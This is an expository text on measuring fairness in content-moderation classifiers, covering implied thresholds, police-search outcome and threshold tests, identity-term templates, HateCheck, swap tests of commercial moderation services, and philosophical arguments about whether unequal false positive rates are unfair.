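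The same calculation applies to a classifier. In the two-group example, each group writes 400 violating posts and the classifier misses 100 of them.

| | FPR | FNR | *t* | *d*′ | Implied threshold | Implied cost ratio *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0% | 25% | 2.33 | 3.00 | 32% | 2.1 |
| Group B | 0.2% | 25% | 2.88 | 3.55 | 29% | 2.5 |
| Group B with harsher treatment | 0.6% | 25% | 2.51 | 3.19 | 13% | 6.7 |

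In the first two rows, the classifier treats both groups identically. Their FPRs differ fivefold, but their implied thresholds differ by about three percentage points. In the third row, the classifier flags group B's borderline posts three times as often as group A's. Group B still has the lower FPR, but its implied threshold is 13%, compared with 32% for group A, which clearly shows the harsher treatment.

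Extra greetings have little effect on group B's implied threshold because they lower both its FPR, which suggests a more lenient threshold, and its base rate, which suggests that any given flagged post is less likely to be a violation. These effects largely offset each other. Even if group B wrote a million benign posts and had an FPR of 0.01%, its implied threshold would fall only to 24%.

The small remaining difference comes from the shape of the curve. The model fits a single bell curve to greetings and borderline posts, which are really two separate clusters. Fitting one curve to 50,000 benign posts instead of 10,000, with the same 100 above the threshold, puts the threshold further out, where the curve is steeper. More benign posts then seem to lie right at the threshold, although the greetings added none there. In a lot of moderation, posts are obviously violating, obviously benign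 or truly ambiguous, with little in between, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives wrong answers in that situation.

For the same reason, the method only partly resists flooding. Suppose a group writes 10,000 benign posts and 1,000 subtle harassing messages. The platform flags 100 of the benign posts and misses 300 of the harassing messages, so the group's implied threshold is 57%. If some members add 2,000 crude threats and the platform catches them all, the implied threshold rises to 66%, as if the platform had become more lenient. Prevalence at the threshold would not change, because the threats score far above the window.

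The calculation also needs an accurate FNR, which is hard to get. The earlier stratified sample only narrowed group B's FNR to between 23% and 73%, which implies a threshold between 27% and 54%. That range is wide enough to hide a large difference between groups. An auditor who can see the scores should use them instead of this calculation.

### Outcome tests in police searches

The idea of looking for unequal thresholds comes from research on discrimination by people. Researchers who study police searches of cars, for example, often use a benchmark test, which compares how frequently officers search drivers of different races. The test's weakness is that officers may have legitimate reasons for a search that the records don't show, and these reasons may be more common in one group.

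In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed looking at the results of decisions instead. For police searches, this outcome test compares hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If searches of black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching black drivers on weaker evidence. A hit rate is the precision of the searches, so comparing precision between groups, as the developer of COMPAS did, is an outcome test.

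*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates that hit rates have their own infra-marginality problem. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell low-risk drivers from high-risk ones. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, they hold all drivers to the same standard. But 75% of searches of white drivers succeed, compared with 50% of searches of black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly suggests discrimination against black drivers.

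Their solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds themselves. It assumes that an officer who stops a driver estimates the probability that the driver has contraband and searches if this exceeds a threshold for drivers of that race in the officer's department. It also assumes that the search finds contraband with exactly that probability. For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk of stopped drivers and how widely their risks vary. The data provide only two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate.

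Because there are more unknowns than observed rates, Simoiu and colleagues assume that average risk depends on one component for race and another for department, which combine in the same way everywhere. They make the same assumption about the spread of risk. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. They then fit a Bayesian model to all the departments together to estimate the thresholds and risk distributions.

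They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for black and white drivers are only three points apart, but the inferred threshold for white drivers is about twice as high. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination, while the threshold test gives a threshold close to that for white drivers.

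The two tests gave opposite results in Raleigh. Police there found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. The results differ because, under the threshold test's model, a small group of black drivers had a very high risk of carrying contraband, which raised the overall hit rate for black drivers. Some evidence supports this, since stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband.

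*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in 470,000 searches in nine states. Hit rates were 28% for both white and black drivers and 22% for Hispanic drivers. The inferred thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers, so a comparison of hit rates would have missed the lower standard of evidence applied to black drivers.

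Simoiu and colleagues checked their results by adding random variation to the thresholds and rerunning the test by year, time of day, age and gender. They also replaced race with the day of the week to confirm that the test did not detect discrimination where there was none. When they counted only searches that legally required probable cause, and excluded those likely to involve people on probation, all the thresholds rose, but those for black drivers (8%) and Hispanic drivers (21%) stayed well below that for white drivers (40%). They could not check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when searching black and Hispanic drivers. If officers did, a lower threshold might be justified, just as a doctor would treat a more aggressive cancer at a lower probability of disease.

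Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, later rebuilt the model around the two bell curves of signal detection theory. This cut the computing time for one analysis from nearly two hours to under a minute. They also proved that a higher signal always means a higher risk only if the two curves have the same width. Otherwise, a threshold on the signal is no longer a threshold on risk, which is why Bakalar and colleagues also assume equal widths. Applying the new version to 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City, they found that officers frisked black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence than white people in the same precincts.

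### A test that needs only two rates

The threshold test depends heavily on its assumptions about risk distributions. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second. They fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well if it is easier to tell guilty from innocent people in the second group. The same figures could therefore reflect discrimination against either group, and the test can identify which one only by relying on the model's assumptions about how risk varies between places.

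Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, therefore propose a more cautious method that does not estimate thresholds. It reports discrimination against a group only if police search its members more often and those searches succeed less often. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. This condition is equivalent to the monotone likelihood ratio in Camp's theorem. If it holds and both groups face the same threshold, the group with riskier members has both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate. A group that police search more often but with less success must therefore face a lower threshold.

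The condition held approximately in data on loans, law students, COMPAS scores and police stops. In simulations based on those data, the test was sometimes inconclusive, but its findings of discrimination were almost always correct. Gaebler and Goel then applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) uses a design inspired by this test to study which papers get accepted in peer review, replacing contraband with later indicators of a paper's quality.

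An auditor of a moderation system could compare the share of each group's posts that the platform removes with the share of those removals that are correct. Reviewers would need to label only removed posts, because neither figure requires the FNR. In the two-group example with harsher treatment, half of group B's removals are correct, compared with 75% of group A's, which points to a lower threshold for group B. But the platform removes only 1.2% of group B's posts, compared with 3.8% of group A's, because greetings make up so much of what group B writes. The two comparisons disagree, so the test is inconclusive and misses a threefold difference in treatment. Gaebler and Goel likewise found that their test detects discrimination less often when base rates are further apart.

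The test can also give a wrong result if risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. This is a real possibility in moderation, where a classifier may separate abuse from banter well in standard English but poorly in a dialect that is rare in its training data.

### Biased labels and coarse scores

Police records have an advantage over moderation data because a search either finds contraband or doesn't, while deciding whether a post breaks a rule takes judgement. Biased labels can hide unequal thresholds, just as they can hide a gap in FPRs. If 60% of group B's posts at the threshold are violations and reviewers mislabel half of the benign ones as violations, the measured share rises to 80%, the same as group A's. Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

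A test at the threshold also misses errors far above it, such as harmless greetings that score 0.95 because they contain the word "gay". The auditor can find these errors by checking calibration at every score or by measuring the flag rate for obviously harmless posts.

A classifier can also discriminate when its labels are right and its scores are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants without recording anyone's race. Black applicants tend to live in areas where more people default, but within each area, black and white applicants default equally often. The bank bases its scores only on postal area, ignoring income and credit history. Black and white applicants with the same score therefore default at the same rate, and the bank applies one threshold to everyone. Yet it turns away nearly all black applicants, including many whose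 incomes and credit histories would have shown they were likely to repay. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in particular neighbourhoods.

A moderation classifier can do something similar by accident. Suppose group B writes 1,000 posts containing a certain slang word, and 550 of them break the rule. The classifier can't distinguish the violations from the benign uses, so it gives every post a score of 0.55, which is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, it removes all 1,000, including 450 benign ones. A classifier that used context might divide them into 500 posts with a 95% risk and 500 with a 15% risk. It would remove only the first 500, of which 25 would be benign. Both classifiers would pass a test for equal thresholds, but the first would wrongly remove 18 times as many of these posts.

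Group B's FPR would reveal this problem unless greetings diluted it too much. A more direct check is to have people who know the slang sort a sample of posts that all have the same score. If they can reliably separate the violations from the benign posts, the classifier isn't using information it could have used.

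## Building test sets in which every group has the same posts

An auditor who can run the classifier can write the test posts and give every group the same mix of benign content. The auditor takes a harmless sentence such as "My neighbour is a gay man", replaces "gay" with "straight", and runs the classifier on both versions. If every sentence appears once for each group, the groups' FPRs have the same denominator, and no group has more greetings or angry quotations than another. Any gap in FPR can then come only from how the classifier responds to the changed word.

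An auditor can also change a person's name or rewrite the sentence in another dialect. In an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69, so a platform with a threshold of 0.8 would remove the first comment and keep the second.

The test's designer still chooses the mix of benign posts, but every group has the same mix. The FPR on a constructed test is in effect a standardised rate, with the designer's list of sentences as the reference mix.

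### Identity-term templates

The best-known templates come from Jigsaw's work on its toxicity classifier, which had mislabelled harmless comments containing words such as "gay". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) traced the problem to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall. Dixon, Li and colleagues wrote harmless templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and toxic ones such as "I hate all ___", and filled the gaps with identity terms from a list of 51. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them harmless, which is about 750 harmless sentences per term.

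They summarised the errors with a measure called the false positive equality difference. If FPR<sub>t</sub> is the rate for sentences with term *t*, and FPR is the rate for the whole set:

False positive equality difference = Σ<sub>t</sub> |FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub>|

Suppose three terms have FPRs of 2%, 2% and 20%. The overall rate is 8%, and the differences from it add up to 6 + 6 + 12 = 24 points. Rates of 20%, 20% and 2% also give 24 points, although two terms now have a high rate instead of one. The sum also tends to grow with the number of terms, so an audit should publish the rate for each term as well. A matching measure uses false negative rates.

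An ordinary test set can miss this kind of bias almost entirely. When Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms to the training data, the classifier's average AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960. On ordinary Wikipedia comments it barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. The models date from 2017, but developers and auditors still use the templates.

### Ranking measures that need no threshold

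An FPR describes one threshold, while many platforms use scores to sort posts for review or apply several thresholds. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, because it measures only how well the scores rank violating posts above benign ones. But calculating it separately for each group can hide bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated a model that gave much higher scores to comments containing "short" than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC was 0.93 within each set of comments, because the model still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones from the same set. When they combined the sets, the AUC fell to 0.79, because many harmless "short" comments scored higher than toxic comments from the other sets.

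They proposed a "pinned" AUC, calculated on an equal mix of one group's comments and a sample of all comments. This score changes with the group's share of toxic comments, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with three measures that control which posts are compared. "Background" means all posts outside the group.

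| Measure | Benign posts from | Violating posts from | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the group | the background | false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background | the group | false negatives for the group |

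In the "short" example, the subgroup AUC would look fine, but the BPSN AUC would be low. None of the three measures depends on how many benign or violating posts a group writes, because every comparison pairs one benign post with one violating post.

Borkan and colleagues also introduced the average equality gap, which compares posts with the same label. For benign posts, it is the probability that a random post from the group scores higher than a random background post, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is ideally zero. It detects shifts too small to put any benign post above a violating one.

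These measures correct for different base rates, but on real posts they don't correct for different mixes of benign content. Suppose every benign post is either a greeting, which never outscores a violating post, or a borderline post, which outscores 20% of the background's violating posts. Borderline posts make up 10% of group A's benign posts and 2% of group B's, so the BPSN AUC is 0.98 for group A and 0.996 for group B. If the classifier became harsher on group B, so that its borderline posts outscored 60% of violating posts, group B's AUC would fall to 0.988, still above group A's. When Yee and colleagues applied these measures to real tweets containing particular keywords, the results therefore partly reflected what else people wrote in those tweets. Templates avoid this problem because every term appears in the same sentences.

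### HateCheck and functional tests

Identity templates mostly contain simple statements, but classifiers often fail on harder kinds of harmless post. Wang and Song covered such posts with *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 29 functional tests. Each test checks one ability, such as recognising that someone is quoting hate speech to oppose it. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests by reviewing research and interviewing people, wrote the cases, and had annotators check them.

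Many of the harmless cases share words with hateful ones. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) illustrates this with "I hate women", which a model should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. An auditor can compare false positives by kind of post and by the group mentioned, without having raters sort real posts into strata. The comparison is fair only if each group has the same cases, and HateCheck's reclaimed slur cases differ between groups.

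Functional tests also allow comparisons between languages, where real posts share no text that could be matched. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. This makes the languages more comparable but removes a kind of harmless post that classifiers often misclassify.

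HateCheck's original results for two commercial systems and several research models are now mainly of historical interest. The test cases remain useful, though developers may have trained newer models on them.

### Swap tests of commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues added a swap test to their audit of five services, so that differences between the groups' test posts could not affect the comparison. They made 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, and compared the scores for sentences that differed only in which term they used. Of the sentence pairs, 25,738 came from Jigsaw's templates and 9,190 from real posts in HateXplain.

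Terms for most marginalised groups received higher hate scores than terms for their dominant counterparts, though some differences were small. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service and both datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, and the broader LGBTQ+ label raised them by 0.05. Terms for Latino people usually received slightly lower scores than terms for white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

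The swap test results sometimes did not match the error rates. Google's service had such high FPRs on posts about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected the word "Muslim" to raise its scores considerably, but the swap test showed no large effect. They suggest that related words, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors. An auditor who had compared only FPRs might have wrongly attributed the errors to the word "Muslim".

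In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) studied five services, including Anthropic's Claude prompted to act as a moderator. Using only text that should not be filtered, they divided the FPR for text about each group by the FPR for all text. A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags text about the group at twice the overall rate.

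To find harmless creative writing without paying people to label it, they collected summaries of films and television episodes. They treated a summary as acceptable if the film was rated no higher than PG-13 or the episode no higher than TV-14. This rule is cautious because a summary is usually milder than the film. They combined these summaries with an OpenAI moderation dataset into a collection of 23,722 texts relevant to generative AI. For each service that returned yes-or-no flags, the table compares its worst result for any group on that collection with its result for the same group on Jigsaw's templates.

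| Service and group | Generative AI collection | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, men | 5.05 | 0.0 |
| Anthropic, men | 2.96 | 1.91 |
| Llama Guard, non-Christian religions | 2.35 | 0.71 |

OpenAI's service flagged acceptable text about men in the film and television data at five times its overall rate, but it flagged none of the harmless templates about men. Films about men may contain more shootings, and violence was the most common theme in a sample of the service's false positives on the film and television data. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from these data whether the identity itself caused the extra flags.

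The zero doesn't prove equal treatment either. OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates, and most groups had a result close to zero. The exceptions were LGBT people, at 3.59, and straight people, at 1.83. Training on templates can remove errors on short, simple sentences without removing them from longer posts, so an auditor needs some sentences the developer has never seen.

Both audits cover particular versions of the services. Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2024 and warn that later changes could alter the results. Anyone choosing a moderation service now would do better to rerun the tests than to rely on the published rankings.

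### When identical cases have different labels

Giving each group the same cases does not help if people label those cases differently depending on the group. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Illusion of Fairness* with data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination. Researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in the United States, varying the applicant's age while keeping skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones.

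Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate the employers. Here, a false positive is good for the applicant, because it means a callback for someone the employer rejected. A higher FPR therefore indicates more favourable treatment.

They first tried the common remedy of randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Before the deletions, a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, had an FPR 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants than for older ones. Afterwards it was 3.1 points lower, so the discrimination against older applicants seemed to have slightly reversed.

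But the test data still treated the employers' decisions as correct. Some older applicants counted as rightly rejected only because employers had discriminated against them. Since the résumés were comparable by design, the two groups should have had equal callback rates. Sariola and colleagues therefore repaired the test labels:

1. They trained a model to predict callbacks from each résumé and the applicant's age.
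2. They switched the age on each résumé and recorded how much the prediction changed.
3. They removed callbacks from the younger applicants whom age seemed to have helped most, and gave callbacks to an equal number of rejected older applicants, until the two rates matched.

Measured against the repaired labels, the random forest trained on the resampled data favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. A neural network trained on the same data favoured them by 9.5 points, which the paper's abstract reports as "about 10%". The exact size of the gap depends on which labels the repair changed, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. But measuring against the employers' labels gave the wrong direction for the gap as well as the wrong size.

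The same thing could happen in moderation if raters label each version of a swapped sentence separately. If they mark a harmless sentence as abusive in one dialect but not in another, the version marked abusive drops out of the denominator of its group's false positive rate. In a template test, the designer avoids this by giving all versions the same label, which is reasonable only if they mean the same thing.

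### Does a swapped sentence keep its meaning?

"I am a gay man" stays harmless when "gay" is replaced with "straight". But "The law stopped black people from voting" describes American history, and replacing "black" with "white" makes it a false claim that a reader might take as a provocation. A reclaimed slur often has no counterpart for the dominant group. Changing a post's dialect is even harder, because it alters many words at once, and people who speak both dialects need to check that the versions are equally harmless.

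Hartmann and colleagues state that their test assumes both terms in a pair are neutral and neither interacts with the rest of the sentence in a special way, for example by evoking a stereotype. Templates meet these conditions more easily than real posts, but they leave out a lot. Jigsaw's templates contained none of the terms for disabled people, and HateXplain contained very few, so the swap test could not support a firm conclusion about that group.

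A swap test also detects only errors that depend on the swapped words. Hartmann and colleagues examined the causes of 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. For four of the services, they attributed 15% to 27% of these errors to an identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence, and for Perspective only 6%. Other causes included dialect, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. A classifier could pass every identity-term swap and still remove many harmless posts in which members of a group don't mention it. It could also pass by flagging nothing, as the keyword list did in Hindi, so the test set needs violating sentences too.

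### Template rates and platform rates

An FPR measured on template sentences shows how the classifier responds to chosen sentences, while an FPR measured on ordinary traffic also depends on how often people write such sentences. In this invented example, the classifier flags 20% of harmless test sentences when they name group F and 2% of the same sentences when they name group G. Each group's members write 100,000 benign posts a month. Assume that the classifier flags real posts naming a group as often as it flags the test sentences, and flags 0.3% of all other benign posts.

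| | Template FPR | Benign posts that name the group | Wrongly flagged posts | Platform FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group F | 20% | 1,000 | 200 + 297 = 497 | 0.50% |
| Group G | 2% | 1,000 | 20 + 297 = 317 | 0.32% |
| Group F, naming itself more often | 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 + 285 = 1,285 | 1.29% |

The template rates differ tenfold, but the platform rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of only 1.6 because few posts name either group. In the last row, group F's platform rate more than doubles, although the classifier has not changed. The template rate is better evidence of unequal treatment and the platform rate of how many posts each group loses, but neither gives the number of people affected.

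An audit should report both rates at the same decision threshold. For the templates, it should publish the sentences and count the decisions that changed with the group name. For example, if 500 sentences name each group in turn, the classifier might flag 95 only when they name group F, five only when they name group G, and five in both versions. These counts give the rates of 20% for F and 2% for G, and also show that decisions changed in both directions. The audit should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole templates, because thousands of sentences built from a few dozen templates are no more independent than repeated posts by one author.

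To estimate the platform rate, the auditor needs a labelled sample of ordinary posts, and must count how many name each group and how often the classifier flags those. The auditor can also use this sample to check the assumption behind the table. If the classifier flags 20% of the test sentences about group F but only 4% of real benign posts that name it, the test sentences are harder to classify than what people usually write, and multiplying the 20% rate by the number of such posts would overstate how many are wrongly flagged fivefold.

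## Whether an unequal false positive rate is unfair

An auditor with a sound sample and good labels may still not know whether an unequal false positive rate is unfair. For example, a platform might wrongly remove 1.0% of group A's benign posts and 0.2% of group B's. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this treats group A unfairly, partly because they disagree about what fairness concerns. Some ask whether the platform treats comparable posts alike, while others ask how much its mistakes burden people who did nothing wrong.

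### The benign-volume argument

The objection that Bakalar and colleagues make about birthday greetings amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Obvious benign posts are never at risk of removal.
2. A measure of fairness should not change when the only change is in the number of posts that were never at risk.
3. A group's FPR falls when its members write more obvious benign posts.

If all three are true, the FPR is not a sound measure of fairness.

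Obvious posts are sometimes at risk, as with the toxicity classifier that flagged harmless comments containing the word "gay". An auditor can check for this by labelling a sample of greetings from each group. People who know the rule and the group's way of writing should decide which posts are obvious before they see the classifier's decisions, so that the definition of "obvious" doesn't depend on those decisions. Most classifiers give the same post the same score every time, so in hindsight no post that stayed up was ever at risk. If the auditor dropped all of those posts, only the mistakes would remain among the harmless posts, and every group's FPR would be 100%.

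The claim that greetings lower the FPR is simple arithmetic, but it matters for a comparison only when groups differ in their benign mix.

Most of the disagreement is about whether a fairness measure should ignore posts that were never at risk. A defender of the FPR can argue that it gives the chance that a post drawn at random from all the group's harmless posts is removed. That chance is 1 in 100 for group A and 1 in 500 for group B. If group B's members mostly send greetings, posting is safer for them on average, and a measure that ignored those greetings would miss this.

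But people don't choose what to post at random. A member of group B who angrily quotes an insult has the same 10% chance of losing that post as a member of group A, no matter how many greetings other people post. The greetings also don't reduce the number of harmless posts that members lose, which is 0.1 per person per month in both groups. If a group's experience means how many harmless posts its members lose, errors per user is a better measure than the FPR. The FPR is appropriate only if people care about the share of their harmless posts that stays up.

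Self-censorship is also a problem for the random-post reply. Suppose group A's members get tired of removals and replace half of their 1,000 borderline posts with greetings. The classifier now wrongly removes 50 of their 10,000 benign posts, so the FPR falls from 1.0% to 0.5%. A random benign post is less likely to be removed, but only because members have stopped writing some of what they wanted to write.

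The benign-volume argument is therefore a sound objection to using raw FPRs to test whether a classifier treats groups alike when their benign mixes differ. It doesn't show that false positives are irrelevant to fairness, or that every kind of FPR is unsound, since extra greetings don't change a standardised FPR. Anyone who accepts the argument should be equally wary of precision, because crude threats distort it in a similar way.

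### Long's case against equal rates

The philosopher Long makes the more radical claim that unequal FPRs are not unfair in themselves, whatever the groups post. Long's main example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know people's stride lengths but not their heights. Stride predicts height in the same way for both sexes, so 80% of men and 80% of women with a stride of 160 are too tall. The organisers exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more.

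| | People short enough to go | Wrongly excluded | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Men | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The rule uses only stride, so it treats a man and a woman with the same stride identically. Men's FPR is higher because men are taller on average. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while accepting men who were just as likely to be too tall. The gap is therefore not evidence that the rule uses a proxy for sex, and closing it would require the organisers to take sex into account.

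Long considers a procedure fair if it gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it might wrong, and the decision threshold reflects that weight. If mistakes do the same harm in each group, a fair procedure applies the same threshold to everyone and uses scores that mean the same thing in each group, even when base rates differ.

In a second example, a lecturer teaches two sections of a class. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the lecturer sometimes gives the wrong grade.

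| | Papers that deserve an A | Papers that deserve a B | Bs given | Undeserved Bs | Share of Bs that are undeserved | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Section 2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students in his section who wrote A papers were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can object to the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B was just as likely to be wrong. If a gap in some measure gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a fairness complaint based on it, and the gap alone doesn't make the procedure unfair.

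This reply is too quick, because the 20% is the chance that a B is undeserved, while Filbert is asking how likely an A paper is to get a B. Suppose the A papers in the two sections were equally good, the B papers were too, and the lecturer ignored which section a paper came from. The lecturer would then mark down about 10% of the A papers in each section, which is one paper in section 2. Adding the 16 B papers that the lecturer graded correctly, section 2 would have 17 Bs, of which 94% would be deserved. The actual figure is 80%, so either section 2's A papers were closer to the borderline, or the lecturer marked equally good papers down more often in section 2, perhaps because of low expectations. If the lecturer was harsher on section 2, Filbert's paper might have got an A in section 1, and he has good reason to wish he had been in that section.

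Long's conclusion follows from the stipulation that the lecturer graded both sections in the same way. An auditor can't assume this, because equal precision with unequal FPRs can result from fair grading of different papers or unfair grading of similar ones. The auditor therefore has to compare similar papers or estimate the thresholds.

The example also shows that a lower FPR does not guarantee better treatment. If the lecturer had been slightly harsher with section 1 and given it 12 Bs, three of them undeserved, its FPR would have been 15%, still far below section 2's 40%. But Filbert would have been right to prefer section 2.

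In another argument, Long imagines a government that gives money to everyone with a high COMPAS score, to help them avoid rearrest. Black defendants have the higher FPR, so equalising the rates would mean requiring a higher score from them. Some would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. A defender of equal FPRs could say that a false positive harms nobody here, so the government should equalise the rate of false negatives instead, which are people who needed the money and didn't get it. But COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, so equalising that rate would also favour white defendants.

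Long suggests that equal FPRs seem so obviously fair because people are thinking of a lottery. If the organisers knew that 50 men and 100 women were short enough for the trip but had only 120 places, they should give each of those 150 people the same 20% chance of missing out. (The paper says 25%, but 30 of 150 is 20%.) An equal FPR looks like the same rule, but lottery organisers know who qualifies, while someone who relies on a prediction doesn't and can only choose how much risk to accept.

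Long allows that the FPR can matter indirectly. Where a community has already lost many harmless people to detention, each further mistake may do more damage, which would justify a higher threshold for that community. A gap can also be a sign of miscalibrated scores or some deeper inequality, and people may draw harmful conclusions about a group from its high rate. Similarly, if moderation removes enough of a community's harmless posts on a subject, its members may stop discussing it, so one more wrongful removal would harm them more than it would harm a group that rarely loses any.

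### Hedden's rooms

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an example without the social background. Each person has a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and the system predicts heads for everyone whose chance is above 50%. The people are assigned to two rooms, which doesn't affect the coins or the predictions. The following numbers are invented, with 100 people in each room.

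| | Coins | Expected heads | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 50 with a 90% chance, 50 with a 10% chance | 50 | 5 of 50, 10% | 90% |
| Room 2 | 50 with a 60% chance, 50 with a 40% chance | 50 | 20 of 50, 40% | 60% |

Nobody could predict these coins better than the system does, and it treats everyone with the same coin alike. It seems absurd to call it unfair to the people in room 2, yet their FPR is four times as high, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that fairness requires neither equal error rates nor equal precision, and that the example rules out all the well-known statistical criteria except calibration within groups. On that view, the impossibility theorems describe a conflict between one real requirement of fairness and several criteria that fairness doesn't require.

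Hedden's coin example applies less well to posts, because a coin with a 60% chance of heads has no hidden features that would settle how it will land. More information, such as the rest of the thread or the meaning of a slang word, would often settle whether a post with a 60% risk is harmful. If most of a group's flagged posts have middling risks, the developer may have neglected that group's language. Hedden's example proves that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness, but not how often they do in real systems.

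### The case for comparing error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal accuracy of scores concerns what we believe about people, because it lets us draw the same conclusion from a score whichever group a person belongs to. Fairness usually concerns what we do to people, and Hellman considers the balance between false positives and false negatives more relevant to that. A platform that sets a threshold is deciding how many harmless posts it will wrongly flag to catch one more violation. If the ratio of the two errors differs between groups, the platform may have made that tradeoff less favorably for one of them. In the COMPAS data, there were about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants.

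Hellman's claim is more careful than ProPublica's. An unequal ratio is not itself unfair, but it is a reason to suspect unfairness.

For moderation, the ratio has an advantage over the FPR. If the auditor calculates it from counts, greetings and crude threats that the classifier always catches don't affect it, because they are neither false positives nor false negatives. In the two-group example, the classifier wrongly removes 100 benign posts and misses 100 violating ones in each group, so the ratio is 1 for both. When the classifier becomes three times as strict with group B's borderline posts, group B's ratio rises to 3, while its FPR stays below group A's.

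But the ratio of false positives to false negatives still depends on how risky the remaining cases are. In the chemotherapy example from Bakalar and colleagues, using one treatment threshold for everyone gives a ratio of 5.5 among women (11 false positives to two false negatives) and 2 among men (six to three). Hellman is therefore right to treat a difference in the ratio only as a reason for suspicion.

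David Grant takes a stronger position in *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). He defends a revised version of equalized odds as a requirement of fair procedure and argues that it escapes the objections to the usual version. Part of the appeal of such a requirement is that everyone who writes a benign post has the same claim to have it left up, and it seems wrong for that claim to be less secure because other people in the author's group break the rule more often. Long would answer that the platform doesn't know which posts are benign and can fairly act only on the evidence it has. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to judge fairness from the position of the decision-maker, who has limited information, or from that of the people whose posts should have stayed up.

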